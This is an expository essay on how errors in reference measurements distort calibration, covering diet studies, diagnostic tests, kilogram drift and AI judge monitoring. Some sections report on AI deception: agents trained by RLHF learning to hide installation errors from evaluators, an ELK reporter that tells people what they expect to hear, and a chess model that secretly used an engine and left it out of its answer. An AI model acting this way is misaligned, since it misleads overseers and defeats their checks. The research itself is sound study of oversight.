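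To estimate that expected value, researchers need reference values. According to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, a gold standard in this field measures true intake with only classical error, as several weeks of food diaries supposedly do. Such diaries are seldom practical, so researchers usually use an "alloyed" gold standard, such as repeated interviews about the previous day's food. It is more accurate than the questionnaire, but its errors may not be classical. By using it as the reference, researchers implicitly assume that it is unbiased.

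Wacholder, Armstrong and Hartge (1993), in *Validation Studies Using an Alloyed Gold Standard*, examined what happens when this assumption fails. Again X = T + e and R = T + r, with both errors independent of T. Researchers want the reliability of X, the factor by which its error shrinks a slope, and they estimate it by regressing R on X:

cov(R, X) / var(X) = (var(T) + cov(e, r)) / var(X) = reliability + cov(e, r) / var(X)

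If the two errors are uncorrelated, the last term is zero and the estimate is right. The estimate is too high if people who overstate their intake on the questionnaire also overstate it in the interview. Suppose the targets and the reading's errors each have a variance of 100, and the covariance of the two errors is 40. The true reliability is 100/200, or 0.5, but the regression gives 140/200, or 0.7. A real effect of 1 appears as 0.5 in the main study. Dividing that by 0.7 gives 0.71, while dividing by 0.5 would have recovered 1.

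A reference can also lead to overcorrection. If people with a high intake leave out more food than others do, the interview understates the differences between people. Suppose it captures only 80 per cent of those differences, and its other errors are independent of the questionnaire's. The regression then gives 80/200, or 0.4, and the corrected effect is 1.25. Adding back the shared covariance of 40 raises the factor to 0.6 and lowers the corrected effect to 0.83. The size and even the direction of the remaining bias therefore depend on quantities that can't be estimated from X and R alone. *Sensitivity of regression calibration to non-perfect validation data* covers both failures and a third, in which the calibration is right for people in the smaller study but not for those in the main one.

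However, an imperfect reference does not bias regression calibration if its errors are uncorrelated with those of the reading, as Spiegelman, Schneeweiss and McDermott (1997) proved in *Measurement Error Correction for Logistic Regression Models with an "Alloyed Gold Standard"*. They also showed how to estimate the correlation between the two sets of errors using a third measurement whose errors are unrelated to both. In the example where the errors have a covariance of 40, such a measurement would have a covariance of 100 with the questionnaire, equal to the variance of the target. The interview and the questionnaire have a covariance of 140, and the extra 40 comes from their shared error.

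When Spiegelman and colleagues applied this method to data on physical activity, vitamins A and E and two kinds of fat, the error correlations tended to be small. Even where they were moderate, the corrected relative risks hardly differed from those that treated the reference as perfect. This is reassuring only if the third measurement doesn't share errors with the questionnaire. If it does, those errors add to the covariance between the two, and the method counts part of the shared error as variation in the target.

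Researchers have references for energy and protein that don't depend on what people say. In the US National Cancer Institute's OPEN study (Observing Protein and Energy Nutrition), 484 volunteers completed a food frequency questionnaire and two interviews about what they had eaten the previous day. They also drank water containing rare isotopes and collected their urine. The rate at which the isotopes leave the body shows how much energy a person uses, and the nitrogen in the urine shows how much protein they have eaten.

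Kipnis, Subar and colleagues (2003), in *Structure of Dietary Measurement Error*, used these biomarkers as the reference and estimated that a true relative risk of 2 for protein or energy intake would appear as 1.1 or less in a study that used the questionnaire. On the logarithmic scale, where such effects add up, that is at most 14 per cent of the true effect. For protein adjusted for total energy intake, the relative risk would appear as about 1.3, or about 38 per cent of the true effect. Researchers who used the interviews as their reference would have underestimated the attenuation, by up to 60 per cent for energy-adjusted protein.

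The likely reason is that the questionnaire and the interview both depend on the same person's memory and candour. Someone who forgets snacks, or would rather not mention them, leaves them out both times. An earlier analysis of 160 women in Cambridge, *Empirical evidence of correlated biases in dietary assessment*, allowed for biases that each person repeats across instruments. It suggested that the attenuation could be 51 per cent greater than the standard approach would estimate. In that case a study would need to be about 2.3 times as large, because the required sample grows with the square of the attenuation.

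These results don't contradict those of Spiegelman and colleagues, who looked at other nutrients. But few nutrients have a biomarker that measures the absolute amount eaten. For the rest, researchers have to guess whether the errors resemble those for protein, and the evidence from energy and protein gives them little reason to assume the errors are independent.

Diagnostic tests raise similar difficulties. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease, and both a new test and the reference test are right 90 per cent of the time in sick and healthy patients alike. If their errors are independent, both tests are right on 81 per cent of patients and both are wrong on 1 per cent. They therefore agree on 82 per cent, and the new test appears to be 82 per cent accurate instead of 90. If both tests always err on the same patients, the new test appears perfect. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy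 Using a "Fuzzy Gold Standard"* reports simulations in which independent errors lower the estimated accuracy and dependent errors can inflate it.

Dependent errors don't necessarily make a test look better than it is, as *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test accuracy* discusses. If the two tests in the example are both wrong on 3 per cent of the patients, their errors are positively related, but they agree on only 86 per cent, still below the true accuracy of 90 per cent. Agreement overstates accuracy only when the tests share more than half of their errors. Someone who knows only that a reference and a test share some errors can't tell whether the apparent accuracy is too high or too low.

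### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator can judge everything they see correctly and still supply a faulty reference because they didn't see enough. AI developers face this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of outputs or actions, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices and then train an AI system to score highly on it. If the evaluators see everything, and choose the better option more often when the difference in value is larger, developers can infer the value of every course of events up to a constant, which is enough to determine which behaviour is best.

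Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when the evaluators see only part of the events. They assume that someone who observes o forms a belief about what actually happened, and rates it at the average value under that belief:

G_obs = sum over possible events s of (believed probability of s given o) × G(s)

where G(s) is the true value of the events. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF recovers G_obs instead of G, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. The system therefore learns to do what looks best to the evaluator. This is the earlier result again, with the evaluator's expectation as the reference value.

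Two of their examples concern an AI agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. In the first, the agent can skip a package called CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. A silent log could mean that the agent skipped the package or hid a failed installation. As an illustration with made-up values, a successful installation is worth 6, skipping 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −7 because it is harder to fix. The installation succeeds half the time. The evaluator thinks a silent log has a 20 per cent chance of hiding a failure, and so rates it at −1.4.

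In the second example, the package is NumPy, and normal logging is silent when the installation succeeds. The agent can instead choose verbose logging, which proves success but produces pages of unwanted output. Suppose success is worth 6 with a quiet log and 4 with a verbose one, a visible failure is again worth −5, and nine out of ten installations succeed. The evaluator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a silent log means success and a 60 per cent chance that the agent skipped the package, so they rate silence at 2.4.

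| Package and action | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA: skip | 0 | −1.4 |
| CUDA: install normally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CUDA: install and hide errors | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| NumPy: skip | 0 | 2.4 |
| NumPy: install with normal log | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| NumPy: install with verbose log | 3.1 | 3.1 |

In both cases, installing normally is best, but RLHF would teach the agent something else. With CUDA, it would learn to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent's performance looks better than it would under the best behaviour, and the evaluator overestimates it more. With NumPy, the agent would learn to use the verbose log. This is overjustification, in which the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimation of its performance but achieves less real value. Lang and colleagues proved that whenever RLHF and the true values favour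 different behaviour in this setting, the behaviour RLHF favours involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The first problem would be solved if the evaluator thought a silent log hid a failure more than about 71 per cent of the time, because installing normally would then look best to them. In the second example, no level of trust helps. If the evaluator thinks silence means success 80 per cent of the time, they rate a silent log at 4.8, and the agent can get that rating every time by skipping the package. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on their own versions of both examples. The agents' behaviour changed where they had calculated it would, except in four settings in the NumPy example.

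The problem comes from the evaluator's beliefs as well as from missing information. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy and how its environment works would judge the agent's average performance correctly, even without observing anything. Real evaluators don't know the policy, which also changes during training.

One remedy is to account for the evaluator's beliefs when learning from their ratings. Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the exact beliefs of a simulated evaluator and tested four settings in which standard RLHF had failed. The agent learned the best behaviour in three of them, though they attribute one of those results to luck. In the fourth, the feedback was compatible with several sets of values. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings reveal only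 the average value of the two outcomes. An algorithm could therefore assign a very high value to success with suppressed errors and still fit every rating.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this remedy further. It starts from an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was merely between the ball and the camera. A standard algorithm credits the approval to holding the hand there. If the algorithm accounted for the evaluators' belief that they were seeing a grasp, it could credit the approval to grasping instead.

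People don't form probabilities over every detail of a scene, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". The evaluator's rating is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. The true value is the same sum, weighted by how strongly each feature is actually present. If the evaluator's beliefs vary enough between observations, the ratings determine the value of every relevant combination of features. If the evaluator only ever believes "grasping" or "doing nothing", the ratings give no information about the value of knocking the ball off the table.

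This proposal is theoretical, and it shifts the measurement problem from the evaluator's ratings to the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest using AI models to represent those beliefs, and show that the representation needn't be exact as long as it can express everything the true one can. In the simpler setting of the software examples, Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided the ratings leave no ambiguity.

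### A truthful reporter and one that predicts the label

Developers could ask the AI system what happened instead of reconstructing what evaluators believe. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why training a system to answer truthfully may run into the same difficulty. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of the best-looking videos may come from plans in which a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera.

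To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a part of the model that has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers can train the reporter only on scenes that people understand well enough to label, so they have to hope that it also answers truthfully about scenes that people don't understand.

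At least two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer. The two give identical answers on scenes that people understand, so the training data can't favour either. They differ when the thief has taken the diamond but the video still shows it in place, because the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

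Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and get 20 of them wrong in predictable ways. The translator matches 9,980 of the labels, while the simulator can match all 10,000. Training then favours the simulator, because the task the developers set is to predict the labels.

Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that translating is the most natural solution, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on, and they don't claim that training would usually produce a human simulator. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so for each proposal they look for a conceivable system in which it fails. They think more cameras would help, though a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all of them.

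The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss one of the later proposals for favouring the translator, which rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, on the idea that a human simulator would ignore most of that state. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the video, then answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary a great deal without containing any more information about the diamond. Such counterexamples show that matching the labels can't establish truthfulness, but they describe possible systems and don't show how often training would go wrong in practice.

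### A reference for another quantity

A reference can be free of error and still be wrong for the purpose. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial score that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for people with complex medical needs, but the developers had fitted the score to medical costs, which insurers record in detail.

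The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the programme automatically identified people for enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

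Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the score with the number of chronic conditions. Checking the score against costs could not have revealed it, because the costs were accurate. Using a reference that combined health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84 per cent. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. If people with poor access to care also have more undiagnosed illness, the real gap was larger than the measured one.

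In this case the same medical records contained a better reference, but the quantities people care about are often harder to point to. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that few people hear about. Unless the pictures draw attention to the genocide, the person will rank that world about the same as one without it, although they would strongly prefer the latter if they knew.

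The person values what is actually happening to people, not nice pictures or a favourable estimate. They infer what is happening rather than observe it, so it is a latent variable in their thinking. *The pointers problem distilled* explains that an AI that relies only on such rankings optimizes people's estimates of their values. To do better, it needs to know which parts of its own, possibly very different, model of the world correspond to "people" and "suffering". Sometimes there may be no corresponding part, for example if a person cares about the welfare of ghosts.

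An AI with a good command of English may well already know what people mean by suffering, but that doesn't ensure that training rewards this knowledge. If the reward depends on the ranking, a system that fully understands what the person wanted receives no more reward than one that understands only which pictures the person likes.

A small chess experiment shows how much can depend on which target the wording specifies. In Hoang (2026), *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, OpenAI's Astra model was told it was being evaluated on its "ability to play chess" against a strong program. Only a win scored. In all 20 attempts, the model secretly used Stockfish, a chess engine available on the computer, and it won 19 games and drew one. In earlier tests of this kind, researchers had treated such behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

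Hoang asked whether "your ability" might reasonably include the ability to use tools, which developers train such models to do. When the instructions linked to a file that defined "your ability" as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, the model did not use the engine in any of five attempts and lost every game. Hoang then tried 41 shorter variants, none of which explicitly prohibited the engine, and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. With "own reasoning" in place of "ability", the model used the engine in one of the ten games. With a linked file that read "Your own knowledge", it used the engine in three.

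The samples are small, and zero in five is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45 per cent. But the difference from 20 out of 20 is too large to put down to chance, and it weakens the case that the model had knowingly broken a rule. It doesn't explain why the model never mentioned the engine in its final answer, since a player who considered the engine legitimate had no reason to leave it out. Brendan Long objected in a comment on the experiment that a system is itself dangerous if its users must find the exact wording. Hoang could compare dozens of wordings because anyone can see in the log whether the model used an engine. But people who give an AI a real task need the AI to interpret it the way they meant the first time, and they may not be able to tell afterwards whether it did.

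### Whether a target exists beyond the reference

These arguments all assume that T exists and that R can be wrong about it. Someone might object that many quantities have no target separate from the reference. This was true by definition of the kilogram, which was defined by a metal cylinder until 2019. It may also seem true of qualities such as offensiveness or helpfulness, which appear to consist in how people respond. If so, the error r is meaningless, and a model that predicts the raters' average answer has nothing further to recover.

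Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how physicists dealt with this problem before they had an agreed temperature scale. To test whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to compare its volume with the true temperature. But they could learn the true temperature only from a thermometer, and the fluid in that thermometer might not expand evenly either. Alcohol, mercury and air thermometers gave the same readings at the freezing and boiling points of water but different readings in between.

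In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agree with each other if they are built differently. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, and Regnault adopted them as the better reference. Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. Scientists begin with an imperfect standard, such as the sensation of heat, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

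This history counts against the view that a reference can't be wrong, because physicists found fault with their references without ever seeing the true temperature. A sceptic can reply that Regnault compared readings only with other readings, so the agreement among air thermometers could come from a shared error and shows at best that the scale is consistent. One answer is that physicists later defined temperature through the theory of heat, without mentioning any particular substance, and worked out small corrections to the gas thermometers. But they chose that definition partly because it came close to the air thermometer's scale. Chang's account requires that later standards can give people good reasons to revise earlier ones, but not that a true value was there to be discovered from the start.

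The objection is stronger where careful raters still disagree. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) studied a task in which people read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They used a dataset of borderline cases, each with 100 additional human judgements. Developers usually treat the majority's answer as correct and check a model's calibration against it.

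Baan and colleagues showed that measuring calibration against the majority answer goes wrong even for an ideal model. Suppose 60 out of 100 people choose "implies", and the model gives that answer a probability of 60 per cent. The model counts as right because "implies" is the majority answer. It is right in every other such case too, so its confidence looks far too low. On one part of the dataset, a model that reproduced the human frequencies exactly had an accuracy of 1.00 but an average confidence of only about 0.75, giving it a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had a lower calibration error of 0.14.

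Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that uses one constant to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, reduced RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03. But the average distance between its probabilities and the human frequencies, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model that reproduced the frequencies would have had to move its probabilities away from them to become perfectly calibrated to the majority. Baan and colleagues therefore propose using the whole distribution of answers as the reference, since these sentences have no single right answer.

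Defenders of a hidden target can point out that the distribution also needs interpretation. Some raters click at random or misread the instructions, and Baan and colleagues acknowledge that telling such noise from genuine disagreement is an important challenge. Anyone who removes careless answers needs some idea of what a proper answer would be. The frequencies also depend on who was asked, so a hundred lawyers might divide differently over what a sentence implies than a hundred teenagers. Those who favour the distribution can reply that choosing the raters means deciding whose judgement matters, and that it doesn't reveal a fact that everyone had got wrong.

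Checking whether raters change their judgements when they learn more can help to separate these cases. A user who approved a silent log will withdraw the approval on learning that the installation failed. The user now regards the first judgement as a mistake, which is enough to give the error r a meaning, even if a sceptic calls the second judgement just another reference. If two people both understand an ambiguous sentence and still disagree about what it implies, they may have nothing left to learn. In that case, a reference that records the disagreement is more accurate than one that records only one person's answer.

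## Detecting drift when the true value cannot be seen

Comparing the home scale with the shop's scale can't reveal drift they share, and adding more scales doesn't help. Ten scales give nine independent differences, and adding 3 kg to all ten readings leaves all nine unchanged. The owner can work out how the scales have drifted relative to each other, but needs an outside measurement or an assumption to know how far they have drifted together.

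### The kilograms that lost mass together

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, about 39 mm high and wide. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French name) keeps this international prototype in a vault outside Paris that takes three keys to open. Using the prototype risks wearing it down, so after a round of comparisons that ended in 1992, the BIPM left it in its safe until 2014.

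National laboratories needed calibrations in the meantime. The BIPM provided them using working standards, cylinders of the same alloy as the prototype, which it had calibrated against the prototype in 1992. Its metrologists regularly compared these standards with one another, trusted the ones that seemed most stable, and used them to recalibrate the ones that had moved furthest from the average. Because this left some doubt, they raised the standard uncertainty of the mass unit they maintained from 2.3 µg in 1992 to 7 µg in 2013.

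When the BIPM took out the prototype in 2014, it found that masses based on its working standards were 35 µg too high, five times that uncertainty (Stock, 2015, *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*). All the working standards had lost mass relative to the prototype, by between 18 and 88 µg. The BIPM had noticed that some were losing more than others, but had missed the loss they shared.

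Suppose, for example, that three standards lose 30, 35 and 60 µg. Comparisons show that the first two still agree to within 5 µg, while the third has become 25 to 30 µg lighter than the others. Lowering the value assigned to the third, which seems reasonable because the other two agree, makes the set consistent again, but anything weighed against it still comes out at least 30 µg too heavy.

The standards that the BIPM had used most often had lost the most mass, so Stock suggested that wear during weighing was the cause. *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards* (Stock, 2021) attributes the changes to wear without qualification.

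An error of 35 µg in 1 kg is only 35 parts in a billion. According to the CCM (2015), the international committee for mass measurement, laboratories' stated uncertainties for calibrating a 1 kg weight ranged from 28 to 1,850 µg, so most of their customers would not have noticed the error. But it mattered to physicists measuring constants of nature to prepare for a new definition of the kilogram, and the CCM recommended that they correct their results. The BIPM also agreed to update the calibration certificates it had issued for 1 kg standards from 2003 to 2013.

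Comparisons between countries had not revealed the problem. BIPM's *CCM.M-K4 Final Report* (2014) cited the agreement among national laboratories as evidence that mass measurements had remained uniform around the world since 1992. They had, but the laboratories all got their kilogram from the BIPM, so their agreement couldn't show that the kilogram itself had stayed the same. Their results averaged 9.8 µg below the BIPM's. They would have been low if the BIPM's values had crept upwards since it calibrated the laboratories' standards, but also if those standards had gained mass unnoticed.

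Something similar happened with the US national kilogram, K20. *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States* (Kubarych and Abbott, 2014) describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) checked K20 against two other platinum-iridium kilograms, K4 and K79. Between 1999 and 2011, these checks never varied by more than 4 µg. Then NIST sent K20 and K4 back to the BIPM, which found them 45 and 53 µg heavier than in 1999. K79 had changed by a similar amount. NIST couldn't correct its earlier calibrations because nobody knew when the change had happened.

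Kubarych and Abbott published their account before Stock reported the BIPM's error. Since the BIPM's values were probably drifting upwards during the same years, part of K20's apparent gain may have come from the reference.

### Why the prototype could not be wrong

In principle, the BIPM's discovery could have meant that the prototype had gained mass, but the definition of the kilogram ruled this out as an official explanation. The prototype had a mass of 1 kg "with zero uncertainty", as the BIPM puts it. If someone had scraped 35 µg off it, its mass would still have been 1 kg by definition, and the mass of every other object, expressed in kilograms, would have risen by 35 parts in a billion.

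Even this definition needed a qualification, because platinum gathers dirt from the air at roughly 1 µg a year. Richard (2016), in *Foundation for the redefinition of the kilogram*, explains that the prototype's mass was exactly 1 kg immediately after cleaning and washing by a specified method. In 2014, the washing removed 16.8 µg, so the prototype had weighed that much more than a kilogram beforehand. Richard considers the assumptions behind this rule a weakness of the old definition. One is presumably that washing removes all the dirt and none of the metal.

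The definition fixed the prototype's recorded mass at exactly one kilogram, but the cylinder could still change, and metrologists had suspected for decades that it had. *The SI unit of mass* (Davis, 2003) reviews the evidence from a round of comparisons around 1990. Over the previous century, most of the prototype's official copies, which share its vault, seemed to have gained about 50 µg relative to it. So did 22 of 27 other kilograms, though a few of those changed faster.

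The prototype may have lost mass, or the copies may have gained it. One object changing seems more likely than dozens changing in step, but the copies were made of the same alloy and went through similar cleaning, so they could have gained mass for a common reason. Davis knew of no plausible mechanism for either explanation. Each official copy had been measured at most three times, and the uncertainties of the older measurements were hard to assess.

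The comparisons also couldn't show whether all the cylinders had changed together. In *Redefinition of the kilogram*, Mills, Mohr and colleagues (2005) pointed out that nobody knew to better than 1 mg how far the world's platinum-iridium kilograms had drifted over 50 or 100 years relative to a constant of nature, an uncertainty twenty times the apparent trend. A large change had also happened before. In the 1880s, metrologists chose the prototype because its mass matched that of an older platinum standard, the Kilogramme des Archives. By 1939, the older standard had lost about 430 µg, and Davis notes that nobody knows how much it had lost before the match.

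Between the early 1990s and 2014, the official copies changed on average by only 1 µg relative to the prototype, rather than gaining another 10 µg or so, as they would have at the earlier rate of 50 µg a century. Either the prototype and its copies drifted little in those years, or they all drifted by about the same amount.

A reference that doesn't depend on platinum cylinders can settle such questions. Since 2019, metrologists have defined the kilogram through the Planck constant, a constant of nature, although laboratories still use an agreed consensus value because their experiments don't yet agree closely enough. The prototype's mass now has to be measured. At the time of the change, it was 1 kg with an uncertainty of 10 µg (Stock and Davidson, 2020, *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*).

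Metrologists can also reveal common drift by treating some standards differently from others. After 2014, the BIPM divided its working standards into three groups, using six throughout the year, three once a year and three once every five years. If use wears away the metal, the first six will lose the most, and comparing them with the others will reveal the difference.

For the first few years, however, the scheme couldn't detect dirt from the air, which collects on a standard whether or not anyone uses it. In 2019, the BIPM washed the three least-used standards. Comparisons with these showed that the others had gathered about 9 µg of contamination. Stock and Davidson explain that the BIPM had anticipated this possibility and increased its stated uncertainty every year to allow for it.

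### Three instruments with independent errors

Comparisons reveal more about random errors than about a constant shift, as long as the errors are independent. Suppose three instruments repeatedly measure the same changing quantity, and each reading is the target plus an error. Let V12 be the variance of the difference between the readings of instruments 1 and 2. The target cancels out of the difference, and the variances of independent errors add up, so

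V12 = var(e1) + var(e2)
V13 = var(e1) + var(e3)
V23 = var(e2) + var(e3)

These are three equations with three unknowns. Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves twice the error variance of instrument 1:

var(e1) = (V12 + V13 − V23) / 2

If V12 is 5, V13 is 10 and V23 is 13, the first instrument's error variance is (5 + 10 − 13)/2 = 1, and the corresponding formulas give 4 and 9 for the other two. So a user can find out how noisy each instrument is without knowing the true value. People who compare clocks call this method the three-cornered hat.

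The formula assumes that all three instruments respond equally to changes in the target. Suppose the target has a variance of 100 and instrument 3 exaggerates every change by 10 per cent. Then V13 and V23 each rise by 1, and the method gives instrument 3 an error variance of 10 instead of 9. Earth scientists often use a related method called triple collocation, which the meteorologist Ad Stoffelen applied in 1998 to wind speeds from buoys, a satellite radar and a weather model. It uses the covariances of the readings instead of the variances of their differences, and it can estimate how strongly each instrument responds relative to the others. It would therefore give the correct error variance of 9 in this example, but it would not detect the exaggeration if all three instruments shared it.

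Shared errors cause a more serious problem. Suppose the error variances are still 1, 4 and 9, but the errors of instruments 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.5. The variance of their difference falls by twice the covariance, from 5 to 4, and the results change:

| Instrument | True error variance | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when 1 and 2 share error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
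| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |

The two instruments that share an error look better than they are, and the independent one looks worse than it is. A user trying to keep the best instruments might discard the only one that could have exposed the shared error.

The three differences usually don't reveal a wrong assumption, because three equations with three unknowns fit the data exactly even when their assumptions are wrong. Occasionally the problem shows up as an impossible result, such as a negative variance. With a covariance of 2, the estimated error variance of instrument 1 would be −1, but with a covariance of 0.5, all the estimates look plausible.

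A fourth instrument allows a partial check on whether the errors are independent. If they are, the sums V12 + V34, V13 + V24 and V14 + V23 should be equal, because each contains all four error variances once. With an error variance of 2 for the fourth instrument, each sum is 16. If instruments 1 and 2 share the covariance of 0.5, the first sum drops to 15 and the other two stay at 16. The difference shows that the errors are not all independent, but the same covariance between instruments 3 and 4 would produce the same result. If every pair shares the same positive covariance, all three sums fall equally and the check cannot detect it.

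These methods can detect some kinds of drift. If someone repeats the calculation every month and one instrument's estimated error variance rises, that instrument has probably become noisier. But a constant added to all its readings doesn't affect any variance. That shift shows up only in the average differences between instruments, which would look the same whether one instrument had moved or the other two had moved together.

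### The same method for yes-or-no judgements

Suppose three judges decide whether answers are acceptable. The first is right 90 per cent of the time, the second 80 and the third 70, whether the answer is good or bad. If their errors are independent, the first two agree on 74 per cent of answers, because both are right on 72 per cent and both are wrong on 2 per cent. The first and third agree on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent.

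Someone who knows only these agreement rates can work backwards. For a judge who is equally accurate on good and bad answers, Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is twice the accuracy minus one. The three judges have a J of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. For any two of them,

2 × agreement − 1 = J of one judge × J of the other

The three agreement rates therefore give the products 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of the first judge's J. That judge's J is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90 per cent.

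It could also be −0.8. Three judges with accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would agree with each other exactly as often as three with accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 per cent. Agreement alone doesn't show that the judges are better than chance, so the user has to assume it.

Shared errors again make the judges who share them look more accurate than they are. If the first two judges are both wrong on 6 per cent of the answers instead of 2, they agree on 82 per cent. The calculation then gives accuracies of about 96, 85 and 67 per cent for the three judges, instead of the correct 90, 80 and 70.

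Most tests are not equally accurate on positive and negative cases, so a general method needs more information. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply them in two populations with different rates of the disease. Each population gives three independent frequencies, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the rate of disease in each population.

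Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, in a school district and in a sanatorium. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both places, which may not hold if sanatorium patients have more advanced disease that is easier to detect. It also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which is a strong assumption because both tests depend on the skin's reaction.

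In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described a method for several observers and more than two categories, which they illustrated with anaesthetists' assessments of patients. Their algorithm starts with a guess at each patient's correct category, such as the majority's choice. It estimates each observer's error rates as if the guess were correct, then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each category is for each patient, giving more weight to reliable observers. It repeats these two steps until the results settle.

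Researchers still use this approach to combine labels from many people. But if most observers make the same mistake, the algorithm tends to treat it as the truth and rate those who disagree as less accurate.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, published in 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

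Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025. After allowing for agreement by chance, they found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more. They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Some of this overlap may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so faulty keys could account for a larger share of their apparent ones. Much stronger models have come out since these studies, so the exact figures may no longer apply. Even so, three judges from three companies may not make independent errors, and a developer who assumes they do may be too confident when the judges agree.

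### Anchor sets

Another approach is to repeatedly measure something that doesn't change, as the owner of the bathroom scale can do by weighing a dumbbell. An AI model that serves as a judge can be checked the same way with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already rated.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) deals with a common problem in monitoring AI products. A company has a judge model score its chatbot's answers, and one week the average score drops. The chatbot may have got worse, but the judge may also have changed, since it usually runs on another company's servers and that company may have updated it without notice. If the judge has simply become stricter, going back to an older version of the chatbot would waste effort.

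In Li's method, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor after every few ordinary answers. The monitor calculates the gap between the judge's score and the frozen human rating, and compares this gap with the average gap when monitoring began. Only a change in the judge can affect the gap, because the anchors are old answers that a decline in the chatbot can't alter.

The starting gap doesn't have to be zero. A judge that has always scored too high will not set off an alarm as long as it stays too high by the same amount, so the method detects changes in the judge, not errors that were there from the start. A developer could detect these changes without human ratings, by comparing the judge's new scores for the anchors with its old ones. The human ratings help the developer decide whether the changed judge is closer to people's views than the old one.

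### A test based on betting

The judge's scores vary somewhat by chance, so the monitor needs a rule for deciding when the gap has really changed. Li's rule works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each anchor, stakes some of it on the judge having become harsher. Afterwards,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (baseline − gap))

where λ is the size of the stake and the baseline is the average gap at the start. The gambler may choose λ on the basis of earlier anchors, but not the one about to come. Li rescales the gap so that it lies between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning that the judge and the human rating agree, and limits λ so that the gambler's wealth can't become negative.

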